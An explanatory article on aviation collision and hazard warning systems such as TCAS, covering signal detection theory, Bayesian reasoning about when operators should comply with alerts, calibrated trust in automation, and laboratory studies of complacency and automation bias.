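# When automated hazard warnings and human operators disagree: trust, situation awareness and delay

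## How automated hazard warnings work and how operators come to disagree with them

An automated hazard warning, or *alert*, is a machine-generated message that tells an operator about a coming danger, such as another aircraft on a converging path, rising ground, a storm or a hospital patient whose condition is about to worsen. The system issues an alert when its *hazard forecast*, an automated estimate that the danger is coming, crosses a threshold set by the designers. The operator usually has other sources of information, such as a window, a radio, a second instrument or a colleague. When two sources provide incompatible information about the same hazard, the operator faces an *information conflict* and has to choose which source to act on, often with little time and other work to do.

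After two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956, airlines and governments set out to build a device that would protect aircraft when air traffic control had failed to keep them apart. Several manufacturers had working prototypes by the early 1970s, according to a booklet on the eventual system from the FAA, the United States aviation regulator. The FAA and the airlines concluded that in busy airspace around airports these prototypes would sound so many unnecessary alarms that crews would stop trusting them. Two further collisions, over San Diego in 1978 and Cerritos, California, in 1986, led to a legal requirement for large airliners in the United States to carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which warns pilots of nearby aircraft independently of air traffic control. In Europe, a regulation of the European Commission (2025) requires either the current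 version of TCAS or its successor, ACAS Xa, on turbine-powered aeroplanes that weigh more than 5,700 kg or may carry more than 19 passengers.

### One alert, from sensor to message

TCAS has two kinds of alert. A *traffic advisory* points out another aircraft without telling the pilot what to do. A *resolution advisory* (RA) tells the pilot how to change or limit the climb or descent to avoid a collision. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes TCAS as a layer of protection that comes after route planning and controllers' instructions. According to the paper, it is most active in the final minute before a possible collision.

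TCAS sends out radio interrogations, and the transponders of nearby aircraft, the same units that answer air traffic control radar, reply. TCAS calculates the other aircraft's distance from the delay of the reply. The reply also carries the aircraft's altitude, and a directional antenna provides a rougher estimate of its bearing. TCAS interrogates distant aircraft about every five seconds and close ones every second, and it uses successive replies to work out how fast the gap is shrinking. It cannot detect an aircraft that has no working transponder. If a transponder replies without the altitude, TCAS can issue a traffic advisory but no RA.

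Next comes projection. The computer extends both flight paths in straight lines at constant speed and works out how long the two aircraft have before they are closest. Engineers chose time over distance because a fast jet five miles away leaves a crew much less room than a light aircraft at the same spot. The measure, *tau*, has a horizontal and a vertical form:

- range tau (seconds) = 3,600 × distance (nautical miles) ÷ closing speed (knots)
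- vertical tau (seconds) = 60 × height difference (feet) ÷ vertical closing speed (feet per minute)

An alert normally requires both values to fall below a threshold, and the threshold depends on altitude. The FAA booklet gives these limits:

| Altitude of own aircraft | Traffic advisory | Resolution advisory |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1,000 ft above ground | 20 s | none |
| 1,000–2,350 ft above ground | 25 s | 15 s |
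| 2,350–5,000 ft | 30 s | 20 s |
| 5,000–10,000 ft | 40 s | 25 s |
| 10,000–20,000 ft | 45 s | 30 s |
| Above 20,000 ft | 48 s | 35 s |

A test based on tau alone would miss an aircraft that drifts in slowly from the side, because a very low closing speed keeps the calculated time long even at very short range. The designers therefore added fixed distance and height thresholds that can also satisfy the test.

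For example, an airliner is flying level at 7,000 feet while a second aircraft approaches from ahead and above, descending at 1,500 feet per minute. The two are closing at 480 knots. When they are 5.3 nautical miles apart, with 1,000 feet between them vertically, range tau and vertical tau are both 40 seconds. A cockpit voice says "Traffic, traffic", and the other aircraft's symbol becomes an amber circle. The pilots look for the aircraft through the windscreen and prepare for a possible resolution advisory (RA). Fifteen seconds later, the aircraft are 3.3 nautical miles and 625 feet apart, both tau values have fallen to 25 seconds, and the system issues the RA.

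To choose the instruction, the computer models a climb and a descent, assuming that the pilot begins to respond within five seconds and settles at 1,500 feet per minute. In this encounter, simple arithmetic gives about 460 feet of vertical separation at the closest point for either manoeuvre. But the climb would take the airliner through the other aircraft's altitude, and under the rules, the computer chooses a manoeuvre that avoids such a crossing if it yields enough separation (350 feet at this height). So the voice says "Descend, descend", and the vertical speed indicator marks the rates to avoid in red and the rate to fly in green. If the other aircraft also carries TCAS, the two units coordinate complementary instructions by radio before the crews hear them (Schäfer, Olive and colleagues, *OpenSky Report 2019*, 2019). The episode ends with the announcement "Clear of conflict".

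The cockpit traffic display is a *status display*, which shows where other aircraft are and leaves the pilot to decide what to do. The RA display is a *command display*, which gives the pilot an instruction without the reasoning behind it. A pilot who hears "Descend" cannot quickly find out whether the altitude report, the projection or the threshold triggered the instruction.

ACAS X, the family of systems that includes ACAS Xa, keeps TCAS's two kinds of alert but changes how it generates them. It uses a weighted set of possible positions and speeds for each aircraft, whereas TCAS uses a single best estimate of where each aircraft is. Its designers derived the alerting rules by computation, balancing safety against unnecessary alerts.

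### Terrain, weather and the controller's screen

A terrain warning system compares the aircraft's position, height and path with a stored map of the ground, and sounds an alert when the projected path runs too close to it. Older versions relied mainly on a radio altimeter, which measures only the height directly below the aircraft, so they warned late of steep slopes ahead. The alert begins as a caution and escalates to an instruction to pull up. A wrong position or an error in the map can cause a false warning. Terrain and windshear warnings take priority over TCAS, which gives no voice alerts while one of them is sounding.

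Airborne weather radar sends pulses from the nose of the aircraft and colours the display by the strength of the echo from rain and other precipitation. Wet hail and heavy rain reflect strongly, while dry snow, ice crystals and clear-air turbulence reflect weakly or hardly at all. A band of heavy rain can also absorb so much of the beam that a second storm behind it looks mild or doesn't appear. The picture also depends on the antenna's angle, which the crew or an automatic mode sets. Many of these radars leave the crew to decide whether a patch of red is a reason to turn.

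Weather images sent to the cockpit come from radars on the ground. A provider merges their scans into one image and transmits it by satellite or ground station. This lets a pilot see storms far beyond the range of the aircraft's own radar. However, the image is always some minutes old, so the pilot has to predict where the rain has moved since and where it will go next.

The controller's *conflict alert* is roughly the ground equivalent of TCAS. Once transponders began reporting altitude in the 1970s, computers could project the radar tracks of two aircraft forward and warn the controller if they would come too close. To be useful, the alert has to come earlier than an RA, because the controller must choose an instruction, speak it and wait for a pilot to carry it out. The two systems use separate measurements and different rules, so one can sound when the other doesn't, even if both are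 working correctly.

### Minutes to investigate, or seconds to act

An aircraft flying at 480 knots will reach a storm 80 nautical miles ahead in ten minutes. In that time, the crew can tilt the radar up and down through the cloud, compare the echo with the image from the ground, ask the controller what earlier flights did, and request a different route. Doubt about the forecast is useful in this case because the crew has time to try to resolve it before they have to decide.

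A resolution advisory (RA) leaves 15 to 35 seconds before the closest point, and the response itself uses up part of that, so time spent investigating the alert reduces the separation the pilot can gain. In the encounter at 7,000 feet, a pilot who starts to descend after five seconds gains about 460 feet by the closest point. A pilot who searches the sky for another ten seconds before making the same manoeuvre gains about 210 feet, well short of the required 350. By then TCAS would probably be commanding a steeper descent, which the pilot would find harder and have less time to carry out.

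A traffic advisory gives pilots a short time to look for the other aircraft before any command arrives. This is only 10 to 15 seconds, and it can be shorter in a fast-changing encounter. Terrain warnings also require immediate action. Conflict alerts allow slightly more time, and a controller may have time to check the flight levels of both aircraft but do little else.

### Four ways an alert can turn out

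An operator who receives an alert can accept or reject it, and the hazard may or may not be there, which gives four cases.

| | Operator accepts the alert | Operator rejects the alert |
|---|---|---|
| **Hazard present** | Correct warning followed. The operator avoids the danger if enough time remains. | Correct warning overruled. The danger continues, and the operator may even move towards it. |
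| **Hazard absent** | False alarm obeyed. The cost runs from a needless detour to a new conflict with a third aircraft. | False alarm dismissed. The operator loses some attention and perhaps some confidence in the system. |

The table simplifies what happens in the cockpit by leaving out delay and hazards that set off no alert. Delay matters because a pilot who accepts a correct RA too late can face the same outcome as one who rejected it.

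It is also hard to decide afterwards which row an event belongs in. An RA is based on a prediction of what would happen if nobody changed course, and once a crew follows it, nobody can observe whether the prediction was right. Investigators have to reconstruct the encounter from radar and flight recorders and estimate how close the aircraft would have come. Many alerts also don't fit clearly into one row. A *false alarm* is given when no hazard exists. A *nuisance alert* is correct by the system's rules but unnecessary in the operator's view, and both the rules and the operator's view can be reasonable.

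High climb and descent rates can cause such disagreements. If a crew is climbing fast to level off at 6,000 feet while another aircraft cruises at 7,000, the crew and the controller know about the level-off, but TCAS projects the current climb straight through 7,000 feet. It can then issue an RA even though both crews are flying exactly as instructed. The FAA booklet says high vertical rates cause a significant number of unnecessary RAs. Slower climbs and descents over the last 1,000 feet would prevent many of them. Still, crews do sometimes climb through their assigned level, and in the first seconds TCAS receives the same transponder replies whether or not the crew is going to level off.

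### What the disagreement is about

"The pilot disagreed with the warning" can describe four different quarrels.

Some disagreements are about whether the hazard exists. A crew may hear a traffic advisory, search a clear sky and find nothing. This is weaker evidence of a false alarm than it feels, because a distant aircraft on a collision course hardly moves across the windscreen and is easy to miss. In other cases, the pilot sees a glider that isn't on the display because it has no transponder.

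Other disagreements concern where the hazard is. TCAS measures distance well but bearing less accurately, so its symbol for another aircraft can appear some way off the true direction. A pilot who looks in the direction shown may spot a different aircraft, judge it harmless and stop searching. The aircraft's own radar and an image from the ground can also show the same storm cell in different places because they show it at different times.

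An operator may accept that the aircraft or storm is where the system shows it and still disagree with the warning about how dangerous it is. Katz and colleagues point to busy areas near airports, where pilots may be keeping clear of one another by eye and TCAS has been prone to nuisance alerts. A pilot who can see the other aircraft and intends to pass behind it judges the risk to be smaller than the alert implies.

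The last kind of disagreement is over what to do. A controller may tell a crew to climb when the RA calls for a descent, even though everyone involved agrees that two aircraft are at risk of colliding. Official guidance quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation lists a controller's clearance and fear of later scrutiny by the regulator among the reasons crews hesitate, and neither is a reason to doubt the hazard. Pilots must normally follow the RA even against the controller's instruction. Rising ground can create the same kind of conflict if a manoeuvre that avoids the other aircraft leads towards a hillside.

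These cases call for different remedies. Better sensors help a crew that doubts an aircraft is there, but a crew given two conflicting orders needs a rule about which one to follow. A command display can make it hard to tell why a pilot disagrees, because it shows only the action to take, and a pilot who objects to that action may be disputing the hazard's location or severity.

### Terms for the operator's side

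*Situation awareness* is the usual name for an operator's grasp of what is going on. Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, use the definition of Mica Endsley, a human-factors researcher, which has three levels:

1. Perception of the elements in the environment. The pilot notices an amber circle on the display with "+10" above it, which means 1,000 feet higher, and a downward arrow.
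2. Comprehension of the current situation. The pilot understands that this aircraft is descending towards the airliner's own altitude.
3. Projection of future states. The pilot foresees that the two will arrive at the same place in well under a minute.

A pilot can fail at the third level of situation awareness, projection, even when the first two are intact, for example by wrongly assuming that the other aircraft will level off. TCAS makes the opposite error when the other aircraft does level off, because it projects the aircraft's current path forward in a straight line.

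*Shared situation awareness* is agreement between the members of a team, human or automated, on the parts of the situation that they all need to know. Two pilots may both report the traffic in sight and appear to agree while each watches a different aircraft. A controller may also not know that a crew is already prepared for a resolution advisory (RA) because, according to a 2024 FAA presentation, crews do not report traffic advisories to air traffic control.

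*Workload* is the amount of mental processing a task requires. A pilot who is extending the flaps, answering the radio and reading a checklist on approach has little capacity left to work out whether an alert is correct. Theorists expect workload and situation awareness to draw on the same limited attention, so an extra display meant to explain an alert may not help a busy crew.

*Trust* is the operator's belief that a system will help in an uncertain situation, but this belief does not always determine what the operator does. A captain who has had repeated nuisance alerts near a crowded airport may distrust TCAS and still follow every resolution advisory because the airline requires it.

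*Compliance* means following an alert's instruction, as when a pilot hears "Descend, descend", disconnects the autopilot and lowers the nose. *Reliance* means taking the absence of an alert as a sign that there is no danger, as when a crew stops scanning the sky because TCAS has been quiet for an hour. The same crew can do both, obeying each alert promptly but looking out of the window less and less. TCAS cannot detect a glider that has no transponder, so it gives no alert even when the two aircraft are about to collide.

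## When an operator should yield to a warning: probability, cost and time

An operator who doubts an alert has to judge how likely the danger is and whether it would be worse to obey a false alarm or ignore a correct warning. Decision theory combines these two judgments in a short calculation. An operator can be right to obey every alert from a system, even knowing that nearly all of them are false, if ignoring a correct warning would be much worse than obeying a false alarm.

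### Hits, misses and the threshold

Engineers developed *signal detection theory* for radar in the Second World War, according to Scurich (2022), who proposes it as a tool for aviation security. The theory treats how well a detector can tell hazards from harmless cases separately from how much evidence triggers an alert.

Suppose a system gives every nearby aircraft a danger score. Aircraft on a collision course tend to score higher than harmless ones, but the scores overlap because sensors are noisy and pilots change course. Wherever the designers set the threshold, some dangerous aircraft will score below it and some harmless ones above it. An alert for a real hazard is a *hit*, and silence about a real hazard is a *miss*. The other two outcomes are a false alarm and, when the system stays silent about a harmless case, a *correct rejection*. Two rates summarise how the machine performs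 before the operator has done anything:

- hit rate = hits ÷ (hits + misses)
- false alarm rate = false alarms ÷ (false alarms + correct rejections)

Lowering the threshold raises both the hit rate and the false alarm rate. Baier, in *Evaluating human machine interfaces*, gives the extreme case of someone who has no idea which cases are dangerous but refuses to miss any. That person must treat every case as dangerous, which catches every hazard and raises a false alarm in every harmless case, but their ability to tell the two apart hasn't changed. An ROC curve plots hit rate against false alarm rate, with one point for each possible threshold. Changing the threshold moves the system along its curve, whereas a better sensor or projection lifts the whole curve.

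For collision warnings, the curve also depends on the person who responds. Kuchar (1997), in *Collision alerting system evaluation methodology for ground vehicles*, plotted unnecessary alerts against collisions, using models of the sensors, the vehicle and the driver's response. A driver who responds slowly needs an earlier alert to avoid the same number of collisions. Jones, in *Approaches to Enhance Driver Situational Assessment Aids*, explains that more of these earlier alerts prove unnecessary because the situation has more time to change. In aviation, if TCAS issued its resolution advisories (RAs) ten seconds sooner, crews would have ten more seconds to respond, but more of the other aircraft would level off by themselves in that time.

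The threshold depends partly on the acceptable balance between the two errors, which Scurich calls a subjective value judgement, so measurement alone cannot settle it. The theory combines this judgement with facts such as how common the hazard is.

### Why most alerts about a rare hazard are false

The following example uses invented numbers. A hazard is present in 1 of every 1,000 cases. The warning system has a hit rate of 0.95 and a false alarm rate of 0.02, so it catches 19 hazards in 20 and stays silent in 98% of harmless cases. In 100,000 cases, the expected results are:

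| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hazard** | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| **No hazard** | 1,998 | 97,902 | 99,900 |
| **Total** | 2,093 | 97,907 | 100,000 |

Only 95 of the 2,093 alerts are correct, so the chance that an alert is correct, called its *positive predictive value*, is about 4.5%. Harmless cases are so common that the 2% that trigger false alerts far outnumber the 95% of hazards that are detected. Silence is much more informative, because a hazard is present in only about 1 of every 20,000 cases without an alert.

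A more sensitive detector would hardly help, because even a perfect hit rate would raise the chance of danger after an alert to only 4.8%. To make half the alerts correct, the designers would have to cut the false alarm rate from 2% to about 0.1%.

Writers often cause confusion by using "false alarm rate" both for the share of harmless cases that trigger an alert (2% in the example) and for the share of alerts that are false (95.5%). Cazares (2017), in *The Threat Detection System That Cried Wolf*, argues that this is how developers and operators come to hold opposite views of the same machine. In her example, also invented, an air cargo scanner checks 10,100 items, 100 of which contain explosives. It detects 90 of those and sounds a false alarm for 500 harmless items. The developer sees a detection rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 5%, while the operator, who has to open the flagged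 items, finds explosives in 15% of them.

Cazares then passes the 590 flagged items through a second, more expensive scanner. It flags 108 of them, of which 88 contain explosives, so the share of correct alarms rises to 81%. The share is this high partly because the first scanner has already removed most of the harmless items. However, the second scanner misses two threats that the first had flagged. An operator who looks out of the window after an alert is making a similar second check, provided that the view supplies evidence the first system did not use.

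Low predictive value is common in real systems too. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) note in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* that it occurs even with very sensitive detectors and very strict thresholds. In *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997) expected collision warnings in cars to have low predictive value because collisions are so rare.

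TCAS is harder to place on this scale. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection and serviceability* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) found RAs in 1,084 of more than a million encounters between nearby aircraft in European radar data, or about one in a thousand. On that count, TCAS's false alarm rate can't be much above 0.1%, far lower than in the invented example. But real collision courses are far rarer than one encounter in a thousand, so many of the alerts can still be unnecessary. *A Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to TCAS Resolution Advisories* (Londner and Moss, 2017) cites an analysis of United States radar data in which 51% of RAs came when the aircraft were safely separated by 500 feet of altitude. All these rates depend on what the analyst counts as a case, because a flight, unlike cargo in separate boxes, does not divide naturally into hazards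 and non-hazards.

### When the operator looks and sees nothing

In the invented example, the operator receives an alert, looks for the hazard and sees nothing. Suppose the operator has a 0.3 probability of seeing nothing when a hazard is present and 0.95 when there is none. The operator will then see nothing after about 28.5 of the 95 correct alerts and about 1,898 of the 1,998 false ones. The chance that a hazard is present is now 28.5 ÷ (28.5 + 1,898), or about 1.5%.

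This is an application of *Bayes' rule*, which is easiest to use with odds. The odds of a hazard before the alert are 1 to 999. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by its *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of that evidence with a hazard divided by its probability without one. The ratio for the alert is 0.95 ÷ 0.02, or 47.5, and the ratio for seeing nothing is 0.3 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.32. Seeing nothing therefore reduces the odds to about a third of what they were after the alert, but they are still about 15 times what they were before it. If the operator sees something threatening, the chance of a hazard rises to about 40%.

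In this example, a person who looks carefully still misses 3 hazards in 10, though they may feel that finding nothing settles the matter.

### How likely is likely enough?

Let *p* be the chance of danger after all the evidence. Acting on a false alarm costs C_false, and ignoring a real hazard costs C_miss. Suppose for now that acting always prevents the harm. The expected cost of acting is then (1 − p) × C_false, and the expected cost of ignoring the alert is p × C_miss. Acting is cheaper when

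p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_false,

which rearranges to

p > C_false ÷ (C_false + C_miss).

If a needless manoeuvre costs 1 unit and an ignored hazard costs 10,000, the operator should act whenever the probability of a hazard, p, is above 1/10,001, or about 0.01%. After the alert, and after the operator has looked and seen nothing, p is 1.5%, nearly 150 times the threshold. Ignoring the alert has an expected cost of about 148 units, and obeying it costs about 1. The operator should therefore comply, even though the alert is probably false.

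At p = 1.5%, ignoring the alert is the better choice if a miss is less than about 67 times as bad as a needless response. That is implausible when a miss means a collision between airliners, but quite possible when the response is a long detour around rain that might only have made the ride uncomfortable.

Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, point out that an operator who follows this rule and cannot check individual alarms will respond to all of them or to none. Many people use *probability matching* instead. If they believe that 80% of alarms are correct, they respond to about 80%. In the invented example, a matcher would obey 4.5% of alerts and so ignore about 91 of the 95 correct ones. Ignoring those would cost about 907,000 units, compared with 1,998 for obeying every false alarm.

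### What can upset the calculation

Multiplying likelihood ratios is valid only if each piece of evidence adds something new. Suppose a pilot checks an alert against a second display that uses the same transponder replies. If the pilot treats the display as an independent detector of equal quality, the estimated chance of danger rises from 4.5% to 69%, but if the display only repeats the alert's data, the estimate should stay at 4.5%. A shared fault can also produce false reassurance. When one faulty altitude sensor feeds both the pilot's altimeter and the warning system, the two will agree and both be wrong.

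An operator may also be looking at the wrong object, as the crew of a US Army helicopter probably was before it collided with an airliner over the Potomac River in 2025. Seeing an aircraft pass safely is much stronger evidence than seeing an empty sky, but only if that aircraft triggered the alert. Suppose a pilot sees an aircraft that is clearly no threat, with a 10% chance that it isn't the one that triggered the alert. If the sighting rules out danger when it is the right aircraft and gives no information when it is the wrong one, p is 10% of 4.5%, or 0.45%, which is still 45 times the threshold. The pilot would be justified in ignoring the alert only if the chance of a mix-up were below about 1 in 450.

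The rule also assumed that acting is safe. Let *h* be the chance that the evasive action causes a disaster that would not otherwise have happened, for instance by sending the aircraft towards a third one. The expected cost of acting becomes (1 − p) × (C_false + h × C_miss). With p at 1.5%, acting stops being worthwhile once h also reaches about 1.5%, because the manoeuvre is then as likely to cause a disaster as to prevent one. Analysts check for this with a *risk ratio*, the probability of a near mid-air collision with the system divided by the probability without it. A ratio above 1 means that the system makes a near mid-air collision more likely.

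These two concerns match the exceptions that United States guidance allows, according to Londner and Moss. Crews may decline to follow an RA if they believe that following it would endanger the flight, or if they have definitely seen the aircraft that caused it and can keep safely clear. Seeing no aircraft at all does not meet either condition.

False alarms can weaken responses to later alarms, which is called the *cry-wolf effect*. Sorkin and Woods, cited in Wickens and Colcombe's *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (2007), found that a person with an alarm may outperform a person alone only when the false alarm rate is fairly low. Cazares reports that controllers at Los Angeles airport switched off a radar system's audible alert after a false alarm in 2006. Two days later, a turboprop taking off narrowly missed a regional jet.

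Suppose, in the invented example, that frequent false alarms lead operators to ignore one alert in ten. They then miss 9.5 more hazards per 100,000 cases, and the total cost rises to about 147,000 units. With a stricter threshold, which has a hit rate of 0.90 and a false alarm rate of 0.005, the machine would miss 10 hazards instead of 5, but the total cost would be only about 100,500 units if operators obeyed all of its alerts. A designer may therefore have good reason to accept more missed hazards in exchange for fewer false alarms. For an operator who has just heard an alert, earlier false alarms matter only as evidence of how reliable that alert is, and annoyance at them does not justify ignoring it.

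### What a second look costs

Manzey and colleagues note that when other information is available, an operator can obey an alarm, ignore it or check it first, and checking usually takes time. The check is worth that time only if its result could change the decision. In the collision example it could not, because the operator should act both after seeing nothing, when the probability is 1.5%, and after seeing a threat, when it is 40%.

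Now suppose the alert concerns a storm ten minutes ahead, and flying into it would be only 50 times as bad as a needless detour. The crew should then turn if the probability of a storm is above about 2%. With only the alert to go on, the probability is 4.5%, so the crew should turn. If the crew looks and sees nothing, it falls to 1.5%, and they should carry on. Checking first reduces the expected loss by about a quarter, and the crew has time to do it.

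The effect of a delayed response to an RA can be calculated in feet. In the *standard pilot model* set out by the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency for aviation, the pilot responds after five seconds, as TCAS assumes, and then changes the vertical speed with an acceleration of 0.25 g, a quarter of the acceleration of gravity. Michalski and Drozdowski calculate that an aircraft in level flight then takes about 3.1 seconds to reach the required 1,500 feet per minute (25 feet per second). It therefore reaches the full rate of climb or descent about 8 seconds after the RA.

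During those 3.1 seconds of acceleration, the aircraft moves about 39 feet. After that it gains 25 feet every second, so each further second of doubt costs about 25 feet of separation. If the closest point comes *t* seconds after the RA and the pilot begins to respond after *d* seconds, the gain in feet is roughly 25 × (t − d − 1.55), as long as there is time to reach the full rate. For three of the RA thresholds, including the 25 seconds of the earlier encounter at 7,000 feet, this gives:

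| Time from RA to closest point | Pilot responds after 5 s | After 10 s | After 15 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 s (1,000–2,350 ft above ground) | 210 ft | 85 ft | 0 ft |
| 25 s (5,000–10,000 ft) | 460 ft | 335 ft | 210 ft |
| 35 s (above 20,000 ft) | 710 ft | 585 ft | 460 ft |

A pilot who hesitates for five seconds loses 125 feet of separation in every row of the table. Near the ground this is about three-fifths of the separation the pilot could have gained, and at cruising height it is less than a fifth. The loss is greater when the RA requires the aircraft to reverse its vertical direction. If an aircraft is climbing at 1,500 feet per minute and the RA is "Descend", each second of hesitation loses 50 feet, because the aircraft climbs 25 feet when it could have descended 25.

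If TCAS strengthens or reverses its instruction to make up for a late response, the model allows the pilot only 2.5 seconds to react and assumes an acceleration of 0.35 g. Looking for the other aircraft during the traffic advisory, before any resolution advisory (RA), does not reduce separation.

The standard model describes an ideal pilot and treats every encounter alike, but many of the responses in radar records differ from it. Londner and Moss simulated nearly four million dangerous encounters, first with one average chance that the pilot would respond and then with a chance that varied with the encounter. The estimated collision risk was higher when the chance varied, because pilots were less likely to respond in the encounters that contributed more to the risk.

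### Calibrated trust

Pilots do not multiply odds in the cockpit. Manzey and colleagues suggest that operators learn from experience roughly how often a system's alerts and silences are correct, but not its underlying hit and false alarm rates. In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See (2004) offer a theory of how people use such experience. They treat trust as an attitude that comes between an operator's beliefs about a system and the intention to use it. Workload, perceived risk and the operator's self-confidence also affect that intention. A pilot who trusts an alert and intends to obey it can still run out of time.

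Trust is *calibrated* when it matches what the system can do. Too much trust leads to misuse, such as failing to watch a faulty autopilot, and too little leads to disuse, such as switching off a useful alarm. Lee and See add two further requirements:

- *Resolution* is how finely trust follows differences in capability. It is poor if an operator trusts an excellent system and a mediocre one almost equally.
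- *Specificity* is how closely trust attaches to a particular function or moment. A pilot with specific trust relies on TCAS for the distance of another aircraft but less for its bearing, and expects more unnecessary alerts near a busy airport than in cruise.

Specificity of trust matters in the invented example because the machine is correct 4.5% of the time when it gives an alert and 99.995% of the time when it does not. A single level of trust in the machine would be badly wrong for one or the other.

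Operators base their trust in a warning system on how it has performed, how it works and what its designers built it to do. Trust that rests on only one of these is fragile. A pilot who knows TCAS only by its past alerts may stop trusting it after several unnecessary ones. A pilot who also understands that TCAS projects flight paths in straight lines can see why a fast climb towards a level-off triggers an alert.

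Lee and See describe three processes that turn this information into trust. In the *analytic* process, people weigh evidence and consequences, much as in the Bayesian calculation. In the *analogical* process, people rely on categories, rules and reputation. In one experiment Lee and See cite, false alarms slowed people's responses to warnings, but gossip that understated the false alarm rate counteracted the effect. The *affective* process is emotional, and in their view it influences the analytic process more than the reverse. Lee and See accept rational calculation as a standard for how much trust is justified, but doubt that it describes how trust develops, because experts rarely calculate and compare every option.

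The two accounts differ over costs. The Bayesian rule includes C_miss, whereas calibration compares trust only with capability, so calibrating trust isn't enough to determine when an operator should comply. An operator who correctly believes that 95% of alerts are false has low but well-calibrated trust in them, yet ignoring them would be disastrous if a miss costs 10,000 times as much as a false alarm. Lee and See do include perceived risk among the influences on the operator's intention, and they accept that relying on imperfect automation can be appropriate.

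They also differ over how people learn. For a Bayesian who believes that a system's reliability is fixed, ten correct alerts and two false ones carry the same weight in any order. Lee and See report that order affects people's trust, and that a system that starts badly and improves is trusted less than one that starts well. They also report that a small unpredictable fault can reduce trust more than a large constant one, and that trust has inertia, so that most of a fault's effect comes at once and the rest fades gradually. Some of this is reasonable, since equipment can deteriorate and a careful Bayesian would give recent failures extra weight. The lasting influence of a bad start is harder to defend once the system has improved.

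The Bayesian calculation weights the operator's own observation according to its accuracy. But Lee and See cite a study in which people had more confidence in themselves than in an automated aid that was based on their own behaviour and performed exactly as well. A pilot with the same bias who looked out and saw no traffic would give that observation too much weight.

Experience does little to correct such a pilot. In the invented example, an operator who ignores an alert after seeing nothing will come to no harm 98.5% of the time. A Bayesian would expect this and keep complying, but most people will probably feel that each uneventful outcome proves them right. An operator who ignores 50 such alerts has a 47% chance of meeting no real hazard.

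## Laboratory experiments on over-reliance, distrust and workload

Real hazards are rare, but in a laboratory a researcher can schedule an aid's failures, know which of its messages were wrong, and compare people who have the aid with people who do the same job without it. The job is usually a simplified version of flying, in which a student uses a joystick to keep a cursor on a moving target while watching gauges or a traffic display for problems.

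Much of this work concerns two forms of over-reliance. *Complacency* means checking an automated system less often than its reliability warrants. *Automation bias* means relying on an automated cue instead of seeking and weighing evidence oneself. It can lead to an *omission error*, in which the operator misses a problem because the aid gave no alert, or a *commission error*, in which the operator follows a wrong alert without checking it or despite evidence against it.

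### Complacency when there is other work to do

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence of complacency's effect on performance. Forty people flew a simple simulation on a personal computer in four 30-minute sessions. They tracked a target by hand and managed the fuel, while an automatic routine detected some system malfunctions and missed others. The share it detected stayed constant, either low or high, for some participants and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others.

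After about 20 minutes, participants whose routine had constant reliability were substantially worse at noticing the malfunctions it missed. When monitoring was the only task, people noticed these malfunctions very efficiently, whether or not the routine's reliability changed. Participants were therefore able to monitor the routine, but failed to do so when they also had two other tasks and its performance never changed enough to remind them of its faults.

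It is less certain that this was complacency in the strict sense. Participants could miss a malfunction because they weren't looking at the right moment, even if they looked as often as they should have. Someone with three tasks, one of them mostly automated, might sensibly concentrate on the other two and accept an occasional miss. To rule this out, a researcher would need to know how often participants looked and how often they should have looked, or at least whether they did better on the other two tasks.

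### Missed events and wrong prompts

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment that did measure one of the other jobs. Eighty students tracked a target, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marker on a map, and pressed other buttons when gauges went into a red zone. The eight trials, each just over eight minutes long, included 100 of these events in total. Half the students had an aid that announced events and recommended a response. It stayed silent on six events and gave a wrong instruction on six others. Skitka told these students that the aid could fail in both ways and that the gauges and the map were always right.

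On average, students with the aid missed 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 (3%). Those with the aid also followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65%), although the correct reading was on the same screen. Only one of these students followed none of the wrong instructions. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reports matching rates from a 1999 paper by Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick.

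The aid still raised the overall score. Subtracting the routine events from the totals shows where the students gained and lost, as set out below.

| Average number of correct responses | With the aid | Without the aid | Effect of the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88 events on which the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 | +11.2 |
| 12 events on which the aid failed | 5.6 | 11.8 | −6.2 |
| All 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 | +5.0 |

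The aid produced about 0.13 more correct responses per event when it worked and about 0.52 fewer when it failed. If those rates held at any level of reliability, the aid would stop being useful once it failed on about one event in five. They probably wouldn't, because people adapt to an aid that often fails. Every event also has equal weight in the table, but one collision among the 12 failures would outweigh 11 extra correct responses to routine events.

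The 3% figure may make the unaided group look better than it was, because Skitka counted any button press on the six unannounced events as a detection, even a wrong one. On the 88 routine events, where the press had to be correct, the unaided students scored only 82%.

The students with the aid tracked the target no better than the others and found the experiment just as difficult. Skitka found no sign in any measure that the aid had freed their attention for other work. This weakens the argument that people neglect the gauges in order to do something else well, at least in this task.

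The students underestimated the aid. It announced 94% of events and 94% of its instructions were right, but they put both figures at about 82%. Students who thought it gave more wrong instructions obeyed fewer of them (a correlation of −0.44). The strongest correlation (0.66) was between obeying wrong instructions and agreeing that the aid had let them off-load responsibility for the gauges and the map. Skitka asked these questions after the trials, so some students may have been explaining their own behaviour to themselves. Still, the result fits one of the explanations in Aviation Today, that people make less effort when they share a job, even with a computer.

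These figures do not show whether the students failed to look at the gauges or looked and then believed the aid instead. A designer who moved the gauge next to the alert might help someone who never looked, but would do little for someone who saw the reading and discounted it.

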